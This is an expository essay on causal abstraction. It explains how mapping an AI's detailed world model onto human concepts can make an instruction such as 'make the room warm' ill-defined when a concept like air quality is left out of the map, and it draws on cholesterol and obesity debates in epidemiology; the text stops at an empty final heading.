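# Ill-Defined Interventions on Human Concepts When Another Human Concept Is Left Out of the Map

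## Causal models, interventions and a partial map between two world models

A causal model describes mathematically how some features of a system depend on others, so that people can calculate what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. People often have two such models of the same system, a detailed one and a coarse one. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give the example of a gas. A physicist could in principle follow every molecule, but temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. The two models are consistent only if a change in the coarse one, such as raising the temperature, corresponds to a definite change in the detailed one.

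That correspondence can fail when the map between the two models covers only some of the concepts in the coarse one. Several changes in the detailed model may then count as the same coarse change but have different results, because they differ in a concept that the map leaves out. An instruction such as "make the room warm" then has no single effect. Medical researchers have long known of this problem with treatments that come in several versions. The same problem can now arise with AI, because an AI's internal model of the world may be the detailed one and a person's everyday concepts the coarse one.

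### Structural equations and background variables

Take a heated room with people in it. The detailed model, or *AI-level model*, has three variables: X_T is the thermal state of the room (warm or cold), X_C the state of the air (clean or foul) and X_W the state of the occupants (well or unwell). Each variable has a *structural equation*, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes:

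- X_T = U_T
- X_C = U_C
- X_W = well if X_T = warm and X_C = clean; otherwise X_W = unwell

U_T and U_C are *background variables* (also called exogenous variables). They stand for everything outside the model that determines the temperature and the air quality when nobody intervenes, such as the weather, a thermostat setting or a leaking flue. The model assigns probabilities to their values but doesn't explain them. U_T is warm or cold with probability 0.5 each, U_C is foul with probability 0.1, and the two are independent.

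Once the background variables have their values, the equations settle everything else. Here there are four cases.

| Thermal state | Air | Probability | Occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | clean | 0.45 | well |
| warm | foul | 0.05 | unwell |
| cold | clean | 0.45 | unwell |
| cold | foul | 0.05 | unwell |

If nobody does anything, then, the occupants are well with probability 0.45.

No such list of variables is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces structural equations with a gas grill and notes that the flame also depends on oxygen, which the equations leave out. The modeller assumes that there is enough of it. This assumption is harmless for a grill in a garden, but not when something people do to the system also changes the quantity they left out. Running some heating appliances, for example, changes the amount of oxygen in the air.

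### Interventions, and which of them are allowed

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of the value its causes would have given it. The intervention do(X_T = warm) replaces the equation X_T = U_T with X_T = warm and leaves the other equations unchanged. The room is now always warm, and the air is still clean with probability 0.9, so the probability that the occupants are well rises from 0.45 to 0.9. An intervention can also set several variables at once, such as do(X_T = warm, X_C = clean), by replacing the equation for each one.

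Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. A visitor who finds the occupants well can infer that the room is warm, because under the equations they are well only if it is warm. If a doctor makes them well with a pill, the intervention do(X_W = well) replaces only the equation for X_W, and the room is as likely to be cold as it was before. In this sense, the equals sign in a structural equation runs in one direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left.

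The *null intervention*, written ∅, replaces no equation. Counting it as an intervention means that comparing two models under every intervention also compares how they behave when nothing is changed.

A model can come with a list of *allowed interventions*, and Rubenstein and colleagues make this list part of their definition of a model. They describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, in which people can take out the bulbs but cannot reach the switch. The allowed interventions are to darken one bulb, the other, both or neither. Lighting a bulb is not on the list, although we could calculate its effect from the equations. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", for instance because they involve variables under our control. When we require two models to agree, we require it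 only for the interventions on the list. For the heated room, the list contains the null intervention and three ways of warming the room.

### Why relate an AI's world model to a person's, and why only in part

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that a world model describes how the world evolves over time and how actions influence what happens next. A map between an AI's world model and a person's is useful because the person wants to ask the AI about diamonds, rooms or people, or give it instructions about them, and the AI may predict using quite different variables. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) identifies learning such a map as the core difficulty in getting an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compares the map to a dictionary that translates nodes of the AI's model into nodes of the human one.

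A dictionary can have few entries. Christiano and colleagues themselves consider a translator for a single category of questions, such as which places contain diamonds, and it would need only a handful of human concepts. There are also concepts for which nobody can promise a translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that a concept of its own is a function of whatever concepts another agent uses, given that both make the same predictions and that each agent's concepts fully explain how the observed parts of the world hang together. Their theorem adds one demand: each of those parts, taken alone, must be enough to work out the concept's value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, since any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature, the details of one chunk carry no information about those of another. Where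 a concept does not qualify, the guarantee lapses, though a translation may still exist. (Foul air in a well-mixed room might qualify just as temperature does. Its absence from the map in the heating example is a stipulation and does not follow from the theorem.)

Experiments on actual systems also suggest that some concepts are easier to recover than others. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained small networks to read physical quantities from the internal states of three kinds of AI system that control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The networks' errors were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of those of a control with shuffled data for positions, and between 3 and 22 per cent for velocities.

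In the same experiments, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also checked whether each system's internal predictions matched what the simulated machine did, and found that none of the systems managed its task by faithfully modelling its environment. Writing an AI's world model as three equations is therefore an idealisation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) idealise in a similar way in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model and assume that the AI and its developers have the same variables, which excludes every case in which the AI divides up the world differently. The heating example keeps both assumptions. These assumptions favour both the AI and the person, so any ambiguity that still appears does not come from a bad world model or from alien concepts.

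### The state map and the intervention map

The *human-level model* is the coarser causal model, and its variables are human concepts. The person has three: T, whether the room is warm; C, whether the air is clean; and W, whether the occupants are well. Each has an exact counterpart in the AI-level model. The map connects T and W to their counterparts but leaves out C, perhaps because whoever built it was thinking about heating bills and complaints and never considered air. T and W are therefore *mapped variables*, and C is an *unmapped variable*.

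Two functions make up the map. The *state map*, τ, takes a complete state of the AI-level model and returns the values of the mapped variables:

τ(x_T, x_C, x_W) = (x_T, x_W)

A cold room with unwell occupants becomes "cold, unwell" whether its air is clean or foul. To map a probability distribution, one adds the probabilities of all states that become the same. With no intervention, this gives "warm, well" a probability of 0.45, "warm, unwell" 0.05 and "cold, unwell" 0.5.

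The *intervention map*, ω, likewise takes an allowed AI-level intervention and returns the human-level intervention it counts as. The choice is often obvious, but not always. Beckers and Halpern describe a referendum with 99 voters and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The coarse model records votes only as totals for three groups of 33 voters. Running an advertisement in the detailed model counts as running the same advertisement in the coarse one. But if the detailed model also allowed someone to fix the vote of voter number 3, it would be unclear which intervention on the group totals this counted as, since the other 32 members of the group could still vote either way. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) responds to such difficulties with a practical rule that the modeller must make explicit how each coarse intervention comes about in the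 detailed model.

Any allowed AI-level intervention that ω sends to a given human-level intervention is an *implementation* of it. One human-level intervention can have many.

### Three ways to make the room warm

The person wants the room warm, which is do(T = warm) at the human level. Three appliances are available.

| Implementation | AI-level intervention | Air afterwards | Probability that the occupants are well |
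|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Heat pump | do(X_T = warm) | clean with probability 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (b) Heat pump with ventilation | do(X_T = warm, X_C = clean) | clean | 1 |
| (c) Unvented burner | do(X_T = warm, X_C = foul) | foul | 0 |

The heat pump moves heat without affecting whether the air is clean or foul, so the equation X_C = U_C still holds and the air is foul one time in ten. Ventilation replaces that equation with X_C = clean, and a warm room with clean air always makes the occupants well. The burner releases its exhaust into the room, which replaces the equation with X_C = foul. The third structural equation then always returns "unwell", however warm the room is.

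Under ω, all three count as do(T = warm), because each fixes the thermal state, none fixes the occupants' health directly, and their effects on the air are not mapped. But a human-level model gives only one distribution of W after do(T = warm). Any probability it gives is wrong for at least two of the three appliances; 0.9, for example, is right only for the heat pump. In the formal literature, intervening and then mapping must give the same distribution as mapping and then intervening, and here no human-level model on T and W can meet that requirement for all three.

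More data would not help. Someone who watched the untouched room for years and recorded only T and W would find the occupants well in 90 per cent of the warm spells (0.45 out of 0.5). They would then expect the occupants to be well with probability 0.9 however the room was warmed, which is correct for the heat pump but disastrously wrong for the burner. The AI's model gives all three probabilities exactly, so the problem is not that the AI knows too little.

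In the AI-level model, the burner does not really implement "make the room warm", because it also interferes with the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains an intervention on a variable as one that leaves alone the processes governing the other variables. But recognizing that the burner fails this condition requires X_C. Someone who has only T and W sees the same thing happen to T whichever appliance is running.

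Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* why that person should not rule out the burner by its results. They distinguish actions in the world from interventions in a model and point out that somebody has to decide which action counts as which intervention, a step that people often leave implicit. Suppose that an action counts as the intended intervention only if it changes the target variable in the intended way and everything else then turns out as the model predicts. They prove that, under this rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every experimental test. In the heated room, only actions after which nine occupants in ten are well would count as "warming", so the claim that warming leaves nine in ten well could never fail. A sound reason for excluding the burner has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge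 of what it does to the air.

The same ambiguity arises outside the heating example. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, describe three insurance plans, two cheap and one expensive. The insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" therefore cannot define the effect of choosing a cheap plan. This analyst has merged two values of one variable, whereas the map of the heated room drops a whole variable, but Xia and Bareinboim treat merging as a partial version of dropping.

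*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. Whether the average of the X's affects the average of the Y's depends on how the first average is changed. Raising it through X₁ changes the average of the Y's, but raising it through X₂ does not. The paper argues that the effect of changing an everyday quantity often depends so heavily on how it is changed that it is hard to find even a weak consistency condition that is valid. The heated room gives some support for a less pessimistic view, because warming the room has a definite effect when the heat pump is the only appliance.

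### Ill-defined interventions

The definition needs an AI-level model with its allowed interventions, a state map τ and an intervention map ω. Write P_i for the distribution of AI-level states after an allowed intervention i. A human-level intervention j is *ill-defined* if it has two implementations that give different results for the mapped variables, that is, if there are allowed interventions i and i′ such that

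ω(i) = ω(i′) = j, but τ(P_i) ≠ τ(P_i′).

In the heated room do(T = warm) is ill-defined, and any two of the three appliances are enough to prove it.

An intervention can be well-defined even if its outcome is random. If the heat pump is the only way to implement do(T = warm), the occupants will be well with probability 0.9, and the definition requires only that this probability be fixed. Implementations can also differ, as long as the difference doesn't affect any mapped variable. For example, a white heat pump and a grey one would give the same distribution of T and W, even if the AI-level model had a variable for colour. Because the definition refers to the allowed interventions, a human-level intervention that is ill-defined with one list of them can be well-defined with a shorter list.

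In many textbook cases, a coarse description leaves out detail that nobody has a word for. Two arrangements of the molecules in a gas can have the same temperature, and no one who speaks of temperature could say how they differ. In the heated room, however, the omitted detail is whether the air is clean, which is an ordinary human concept. The person who asked for warmth could also have asked for clean air, and this matters a good deal once the request becomes a goal for an AI to reach by whatever means it finds. The person has the concept and the AI-level model has the variable C, but the map doesn't connect them. If it did, the three appliances would be three different human-level interventions, do(T = warm), do(T = warm, C = clean) and do(T = warm, C = foul), each with a single result.

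## Ambiguous treatments in medicine and in the philosophy of causation

To define the effect of a treatment on a patient, statisticians assume that the treatment comes in only one version, or at least that every version would have the same result for that patient. Donald Rubin built this assumption into the standard theory in 1980 and credited it to a 1935 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines later asked what researchers can still find out when the assumption is false.

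### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how much they change each kind, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

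The trouble comes from the researchers' choice of total cholesterol as the variable. Total cholesterol is a function of LDL and HDL, and many combinations of the two give the same total. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of such a variable *ambiguous* when the chosen value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

A small linear example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a person's percentage risk of heart disease is 5 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL, and that three diets each raise total cholesterol from 170 to 190. The last column instead uses 0.1 × LDL, in which HDL has no effect.

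| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk if HDL protects | Risk if HDL has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 120 | 50 | 170 | 12% | 12% |
| Raises LDL only | 140 | 50 | 190 | 14% | 14% |
| Raises HDL only | 120 | 70 | 190 | 10% | 12% |
| Raises both equally | 130 | 60 | 190 | 12% | 13% |

The last column matters because HDL may not protect anyone. People with low HDL do have more heart disease, but drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, and people who inherit a gene variant that raises it without changing LDL don't seem to have fewer of them. The ambiguity survives this correction. If a diet raises the total by Δ and a share s of the increase is LDL, the risk changes by

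Δ × [s × b_L + (1 − s) × b_H],

where b_L and b_H are the effects of one unit of LDL and of HDL. The share s drops out only if b_L and b_H are equal. If HDL has no effect and LDL has one, they are not.

### What researchers can still learn

Spirtes and Scheines work with a coarser version, in which LDL and HDL are each either high or low. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if exactly one of them is high. They assign these probabilities of heart disease:

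| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| HDL high | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium makes the patient's probability of heart disease either 0.1 or 0.8. Without intervention, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent, independently, have high LDL, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48 per cent. The same instruction can therefore cut the risk to about a fifth of that rate or raise it by two-thirds. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't settle which will happen, because about 61 per cent of them have heart disease, a rate that neither manipulation would produce.

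According to Spirtes and Scheines, one can honestly answer the question of what setting the total to medium does by reporting both values, putting prior probabilities on the underlying levels, or saying "can't tell". Reporting one value as if it were the only one is misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial does this. If the trial's diet happens to raise HDL, the result is 0.1, and nothing in the data shows that another diet with the same total would have given 0.8. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups of patients comparable but doesn't affect which diet the researchers picked.

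They also ask what a researcher could learn without an experiment. They add two diseases to the example: HDL causes Disease 1 and LDL causes Disease 2. The researcher measures both diseases, heart disease and total cholesterol, but not LDL or HDL. Four measured variables give twelve questions of the form "does changing this one affect that one?" If the researcher can assume that all manipulations are unambiguous, existing algorithms answer six of the twelve, each time with "no effect". Without that assumption, only two of those answers remain, that neither added disease affects the other. The algorithms can no longer rule out, for instance, that changing total cholesterol affects Disease 1, because anyone who changes the total has to change HDL or LDL, and changing HDL does affect Disease 1.

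Setting the total can have a definite effect on an outcome when the makeup of the total doesn't affect that outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 if both sorts are low, 0.3 if exactly one is high and 0.8 if both are high. Setting the total to medium now gives 0.3 whichever sort the doctor raises. Spirtes and Scheines call this effect *determinate*. The effect on Disease 1 is still not determinate, so the same manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome but not for another.

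Observational data can reveal the difference between the two versions, because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. Among people with a medium total, the first set of numbers gives a heart disease rate of about 36 per cent for those with Disease 1 and 77 per cent for those without it. The second set gives a rate of 30 per cent for both groups, so once the total is known, Disease 1 carries no further information about heart disease. An algorithm can then give the observed rate as the effect of setting the total.

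To get this result, Spirtes and Scheines had to weaken a standard assumption called *faithfulness*, which excludes independences that hold only because certain numbers happen to match. They also found cases where simply reinterpreting the old algorithms fails. In the cases they examined, the data contained a warning, but they had no general method that was both reliable and informative.

### Obesity and the versions of a treatment

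Epidemiologists usually describe the problem in terms of *potential outcomes*. Y(a) is the outcome a person would have under treatment a. To connect Y(a) to data, they assume *consistency*, which means that if the person received a, the outcome we observe is Y(a). This is trivial if Y(a) has a single value. But if a is "surgery" and three surgeons of unequal skill perform it, the person may have three different outcomes under a, depending on who operates.

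VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, make room for this by writing Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a. The assumption of "no multiple versions of treatment" then becomes

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and every pair of versions k and k′.

A treatment may have different versions as long as the differences do not affect the outcome under study. This condition is also called *treatment-variation irrelevance*.

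The best-known case in which consistency may fail is obesity. Many observational studies had estimated that obesity greatly increases mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that these studies violate consistency. The studies compare people with different body mass indexes (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) without specifying how anyone's BMI would change from one value to the other. Different ways of changing a person's BMI might lead to different mortality even if they resulted in the same BMI.

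Diet, exercise and surgery can all bring a person to the same weight, but exercise may also strengthen the heart, and surgery brings risks. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) reports that Hernán and Taubman expect a trial that reduces obesity through exercise to show lower mortality than one that does so through diet. Surgery can also mean more than one treatment. *Bariatric Surgery and Cardiovascular Disease* (Katsoulis et al., 2024) describes earlier studies that treated weight-loss surgery as a one-off event and overlooked the preparation for it, which could itself affect the risk of heart disease.

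The economist John DiNardo made a similar point in 2007 using the weight-loss drug Redux. Some people who took it developed heart problems. According to Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo hates Freakonomics* (2008), the consensus seemed to be that the drug's side effects, not the weight loss, were responsible. DiNardo concluded that it makes more sense to discuss the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than the effect of obesity.

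### Specifying the version or averaging over versions

Hernán draws the same conclusion. On the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's page *Miguel Hernan*, he gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a causal question that people take for granted but that isn't a good scientific question. A better question names the treatment, such as an hour of exercise a day. This helps policymakers, since a government can promote exercise or tax sugar but cannot directly set its citizens' BMI.

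It is less obvious when to stop specifying a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who start differ in whether they continue for at least three months, whether they also give other food, and whether they feed at the breast or with a bottle. Almost any treatment has different versions if one looks closely enough. VanderWeele (2018) proposes specifying the circumstances until they, together with the laws of nature, entail a unique value or probability distribution for the outcome. Further detail is then unnecessary, but a researcher needs to know a good deal about the causes of the outcome to recognize that point. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al.*, complain that this approach never makes clear what an intervention is,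 let alone a well-defined one.

Specifying the version also may not help when the decision-maker can't choose it. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may have no say over who performs it, and the best surgeon in a country cannot perform every operation. For such decisions, VanderWeele and Hernán treat the version as a separate variable and average over it. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients survive with one surgeon and 60 per cent with another, and that the better surgeon performs 70 per cent of the operations. Survival after surgery is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If 75 per cent survive with radiation, surgery is the better choice for a patient who cannot pick the surgeon.

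Researchers can estimate this average without knowing who operated on whom. In a randomised trial, the usual comparison between the groups is enough. In an observational study, researchers must also adjust for anything that influences both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon performs it. A patient's health plan might influence both, and leaving it out can bias the result even if the plan doesn't affect survival in any other way.

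The average holds only for the current way of assigning surgeons. In a hospital where the better surgeon performs 20 per cent of the operations, survival after surgery falls to 66 per cent and radiation becomes the better choice, although each surgeon's survival rate is the same as before. VanderWeele and Hernán accept this limit and add that a treatment that does worse on average may have a rarely used version that is better than every version of the other treatment.

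An instruction can also leave open how to assign the versions. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how heart disease would change if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Under one rule, people who now do less would do exactly 30 minutes. Under another, each of them would do an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by similar people who already do at least 30. Both rules satisfy the instruction, but people would exercise more on average under the second.

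An average over versions of a treatment is hardest to interpret when nobody knows what the versions are. VanderWeele and Hernán analyze data from 229 older adults in Chicago. People who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale running from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms than people who scored 35 or below, after adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics. If there is no unmeasured confounding, this is the difference one would find in a trial that gave each person a level of loneliness drawn at random, either from the levels above 35 or from those at or below it. Nobody could run such a trial, and VanderWeele and Hernán concede that it is difficult to judge whether one has adjusted for everything necessary without knowing what makes people lonely.

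### Effects without a specified manipulation

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect can be defined without specifying a particular manipulation. In a structural causal model, do(obesity = x) sets only obesity, so the definition doesn't include diet or exercise. On this view, consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals, so no study can violate it. It seems to fail only when people confuse a state, such as being obese, with the means of bringing it about.

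Pearl compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, and each of these changes has side effects. Yet we easily talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy the road feels. Doctors likewise measure blood pressure and talk about its effects, although there are many ways to lower it.

Such effects are useful because they carry over from one policy to another. Campaigners can restrict cigarette advertising but cannot directly stop people from smoking. If researchers know the effect of smoking itself on cancer, they can use it to assess advertising bans, taxes and lessons in schools. Pearl also argues that someone who knows that obesity has no effect on anything they care about should turn down a drug that reduces it. But that follows only if the drug has no other effects, and Redux shows that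 this assumption can be unsafe.

Pearl also makes two concessions that narrow the disagreement. He says that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a proper description would capture with many factors, and that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of results unless one adds further assumptions. Setting total cholesterol to medium in Spirtes and Scheines's example is such an instruction, because it means "raise LDL or raise HDL, but not both". Pearl's definition doesn't choose between the two, but it gives a unique answer once the model contains LDL and HDL and someone has chosen which to raise.

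Dong explains why obesity and cholesterol may need different analyses. An *ideal intervention* on a variable overrides that variable's usual causes, affects the outcome only through the variable, and is independent of the outcome's other causes. Total cholesterol is ambiguous even under ideal interventions, because the same total can consist of different things. Diet and exercise may not be ideal interventions on obesity, because each can affect mortality other than through obesity. Dong calls such interventions *ham-handed*.

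Suppose that exercise and a drug cause the same weight loss, which always lowers a person's risk of death by 2 percentage points. Exercise lowers the risk by another 3 points by strengthening the heart, while the drug raises it by 4 points by damaging the heart. Trials would show that exercise lowers the risk by 5 points and the drug raises it by 2, even though the weight loss has the same effect in both. Someone who knows the size of the side effects can subtract them. If trial results differ because of the makeup of total cholesterol, there is no side effect to subtract, and Dong recommends replacing the total with LDL and HDL when the ambiguity is too large to accept.

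For this reason, Dong thinks that Hernán and Taubman were too quick to give up on obesity, which is easier to measure than people's habits and supports more general predictions. But the effect of obesity might also be ambiguous if fat tissue causes disease in very different ways from case to case, which Dong leaves for physiologists to determine.

The unvented burner in the heated room is ham-handed in Dong's sense, and measuring the air would be enough to correct for it. Someone without that measurement sees the trials disagree, as the cholesterol researchers did, but can't tell which kind of ambiguity caused the disagreement.

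### When lower-level differences don't matter

In the second version of the cholesterol example, the total has a definite effect on heart disease even though it can consist of different things. The philosopher James Woodward has turned this possibility into a general condition, *conditional irrelevance*. As Woodward (2018), in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, states it, we may replace many lower-level variables with a few higher-level ones if, once interventions have fixed the higher-level values, further interventions on the lower-level variables that are consistent with those values do not change the outcome. If M is the higher-level variable, m and m′ are two lower-level states that give M the same value, and E is the outcome, the condition requires that

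P(E | do(m)) = P(E | do(m′)).

The condition requires only that the lower-level variables make no difference when the total stays the same. LDL can therefore affect heart disease, as it does in both versions of the example, without violating the condition. The second version meets the condition because both ways of reaching a medium total give a probability of 0.3. The first version fails because the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8.

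The condition presupposes that one can intervene on a higher-level variable, even though nobody can change total cholesterol, for example, without changing LDL or HDL. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand that such an intervention leave the variable's lower-level basis unchanged. If we insisted on it, no higher-level variable could cause anything.

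In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) doubts that Woodward's theory can justify higher-level explanations. Under the theory, an explanation is better the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. A description of every molecule in a gas answers more of these questions than a description of its temperature and pressure, because it includes far more factors that could have been different. Franklin-Hall argues that the higher-level explanation is therefore always worse by this standard, and that the only reasons to use it are practical, such as our inability to do the longer calculation.

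Woodward replies that the extra detail often adds nothing to the explanation of the outcome. Once the temperature and pressure of a gas are fixed, almost every arrangement of its molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The higher-level explanation is therefore as good as a complete molecular one would be, and this would be true however well we could calculate. Woodward admits that lower-level details may rarely be completely irrelevant. In practice, it can be enough that they make no difference for nearly all lower-level states, or for those likely to occur. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to cases in which some lower-level details matter and others do not.

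The reply succeeds only where the condition holds at least approximately. If LDL and HDL affect the heart differently, a doctor who knows both levels can answer questions about a patient's diet that a doctor who knows only the total cannot. In that case, Franklin-Hall's complaint is correct for total cholesterol.

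## Exact transformation and the ways an omitted variable breaks it

A doctor who works with total cholesterol is using a coarse model of a more detailed system. Rubenstein and colleagues gave a condition that the two models and the map between them must meet for the coarse model to be acceptable. They suggest that treatments like the cholesterol diets are ambiguous because the map fails this condition.

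### The condition

As before, P_i is the distribution of AI-level states after the allowed intervention i. Let Q_j be the distribution that the human-level model gives after the human-level intervention j. The human-level model is an *exact transformation* of the AI-level model under τ and ω if ω is surjective and order-preserving (both explained below) and

τ(P_i) = Q_j, where j = ω(i), for every allowed intervention i.

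On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then maps the result to the coarse model, while on the right, one translates the intervention first and then applies it in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues require only that some suitable translation ω exists. In the heated-room example, ω is already fixed, because using any of the three appliances counts as warming the room.

*Surjective* means that every human-level intervention has at least one implementation. Otherwise the human-level model could make predictions about interventions that nobody can carry out. For example, no appliance in the heated room cures people directly, so the human-level list excludes do(W = well) and contains only ∅ and do(T = warm).

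Interventions have a natural order. We write i ≤ i′ if i′ sets everything that i sets, to the same values, and possibly more. The heat pump comes before the heat pump with ventilation, because one can add ventilation without undoing the heating. The map ω must be *order-preserving*, meaning that if i ≤ i′, then ω(i) ≤ ω(i′).

Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong without this. In the first, the coarse model records only the sum of two quantities, X₁ and X₂, which cancel when nobody intervenes. The sum is then always 0, but if someone sets X₂ to 0, it varies with X₁. One can write a coarse model in which the sum varies when nobody intervenes. "Set X₂ to 0" is then mapped to doing nothing, and doing nothing is mapped to "set the sum to 0". Every distribution matches, but the coarse model represents an untouched system as one in which somebody is holding the sum fixed.

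Requiring ∅ to map to ∅ is not enough. In the second example, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model it replaces "sum = 1" with "sum = 0", which contradicts the first.

The heated room example satisfies both requirements because ∅ maps to ∅, every appliance intervention maps to do(T = warm), and the map preserves the order of the interventions. It can therefore fail to be an exact transformation only if the equation fails.

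### Why the heated room fails

Exactness is impossible for the three appliances because the human-level model would have to give W = well the probabilities 0.9, 1 and 0 at once after do(T = warm).

The same argument works for any pair of models. If ω(i) = ω(i′) = j, exactness requires τ(P_i) = Q_j = τ(P_i′). A single ill-defined intervention therefore rules out every human-level model on the mapped variables, whatever its equations. The LessWrong essay *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* makes this argument for total cholesterol.

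A map can also fail when no intervention is ill-defined. Suppose the only allowed interventions are ∅ and opening a window, do(X_C = clean). With the window open, the room is warm half the time, and the occupants are well exactly when it is warm. If opening the window counts as ∅, then ∅ is ill-defined, because the occupants are well with probability 0.45 without the window and 0.5 with it. If opening the window counts as something else, nothing is ill-defined, but no human-level intervention fits. As Rubenstein and colleagues point out, any intervention other than ∅ holds at least one variable constant, and here both T and W still vary.

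### Two theorems about dropping a variable

People often leave variables out of causal models, usually without harm. Rubenstein and colleagues prove two theorems about when this is safe.

By their Theorem 9, one can drop a variable with no *children* and still have an exact transformation, even if people intervene on that variable. A variable has no children if it does not appear on the right-hand side of any structural equation. The intervention map removes the dropped variable from each intervention. Suppose that the heated room also has an energy bill, X_B, which depends on the temperature and affects nothing else. A landlord might fix the bill at a low or a high amount. Then do(X_T = warm, X_B = low) and do(X_T = warm, X_B = high) both map to do(T = warm), and the occupants are well with probability 0.9 after either one.

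One can apply the theorem repeatedly. If the person cares only about the thermometer, one can drop X_W first. X_C then has no children, so one can drop it too. All three appliances now have the same result, a warm room. Omitting the air causes trouble only because the map keeps the occupants' health.

Theorem 10 concerns variables that may have children but that no allowed intervention sets. If the model is *acyclic*, meaning that no variable affects itself through a chain of others, one can drop them as well. The proof replaces the variable by its own equation wherever it appears. If the heat pump is the only appliance, nobody sets X_C, and substituting X_C = U_C gives the human-level model

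- T = U_T
- W = well if T = warm and U_C = clean; otherwise W = unwell

This model gives the right probabilities, 0.45 with no intervention and 0.9 after do(T = warm). The state of the air is now unexplained noise in people's health. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) describes this as relegating the ignored variable to the background variables. It also covers a stricter definition, by Otsuka and Saigo, under which no variable of the detailed model may be ignored.

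If the omitted variable has several children, the model must allow their noise terms to depend on each other. Suppose the room also contains a canary, which the person's map includes and which lives only if the air is clean. After the heat pump warms the room, the probability that the occupants are well and the canary is alive is 0.9, since both depend on the same air. A model with independent noise for each would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Theorem 10 holds because Rubenstein and colleagues allow background variables to depend on each other, which many definitions of a causal model forbid.

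The omitted variable can also lie between two mapped ones. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) uses a small dataset in which smoking leads to tar deposits, which lead to cancer. The coarse model omits tar and has an arrow directly from smoking to cancer. Leaving out tar is safe if people intervene only on smoking or on cancer. If they could also remove tar from smokers' lungs, the same level of smoking could carry different risks of cancer.

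Models with feedback loops need a further condition. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows that substitution works if the equations for the omitted variables have a unique solution once the other variables have their values. Its counterexample contains the equation x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which has a solution only if x₂ + x₃ = 0. If someone sets x₂ and x₃ to 1, the full model has no solution. A model of x₂ and x₃ alone always has a solution under this intervention, so it cannot reproduce the full model's behavior.

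Bongers and colleagues also prove that dropping the variable and then intervening gives the same result as intervening and then dropping it, but their proof covers only interventions on the variables that remain. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (2023) points out that removing a variable also removes every intervention on it. Its opening example is a row of dominoes. A model of only the first and last dominoes correctly predicts that pushing the first topples the last, but it cannot represent someone holding up a domino in the middle. The unvented burner is an intervention of this kind, because it sets a variable that the human-level model no longer contains.

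### What must be true for the failure to occur

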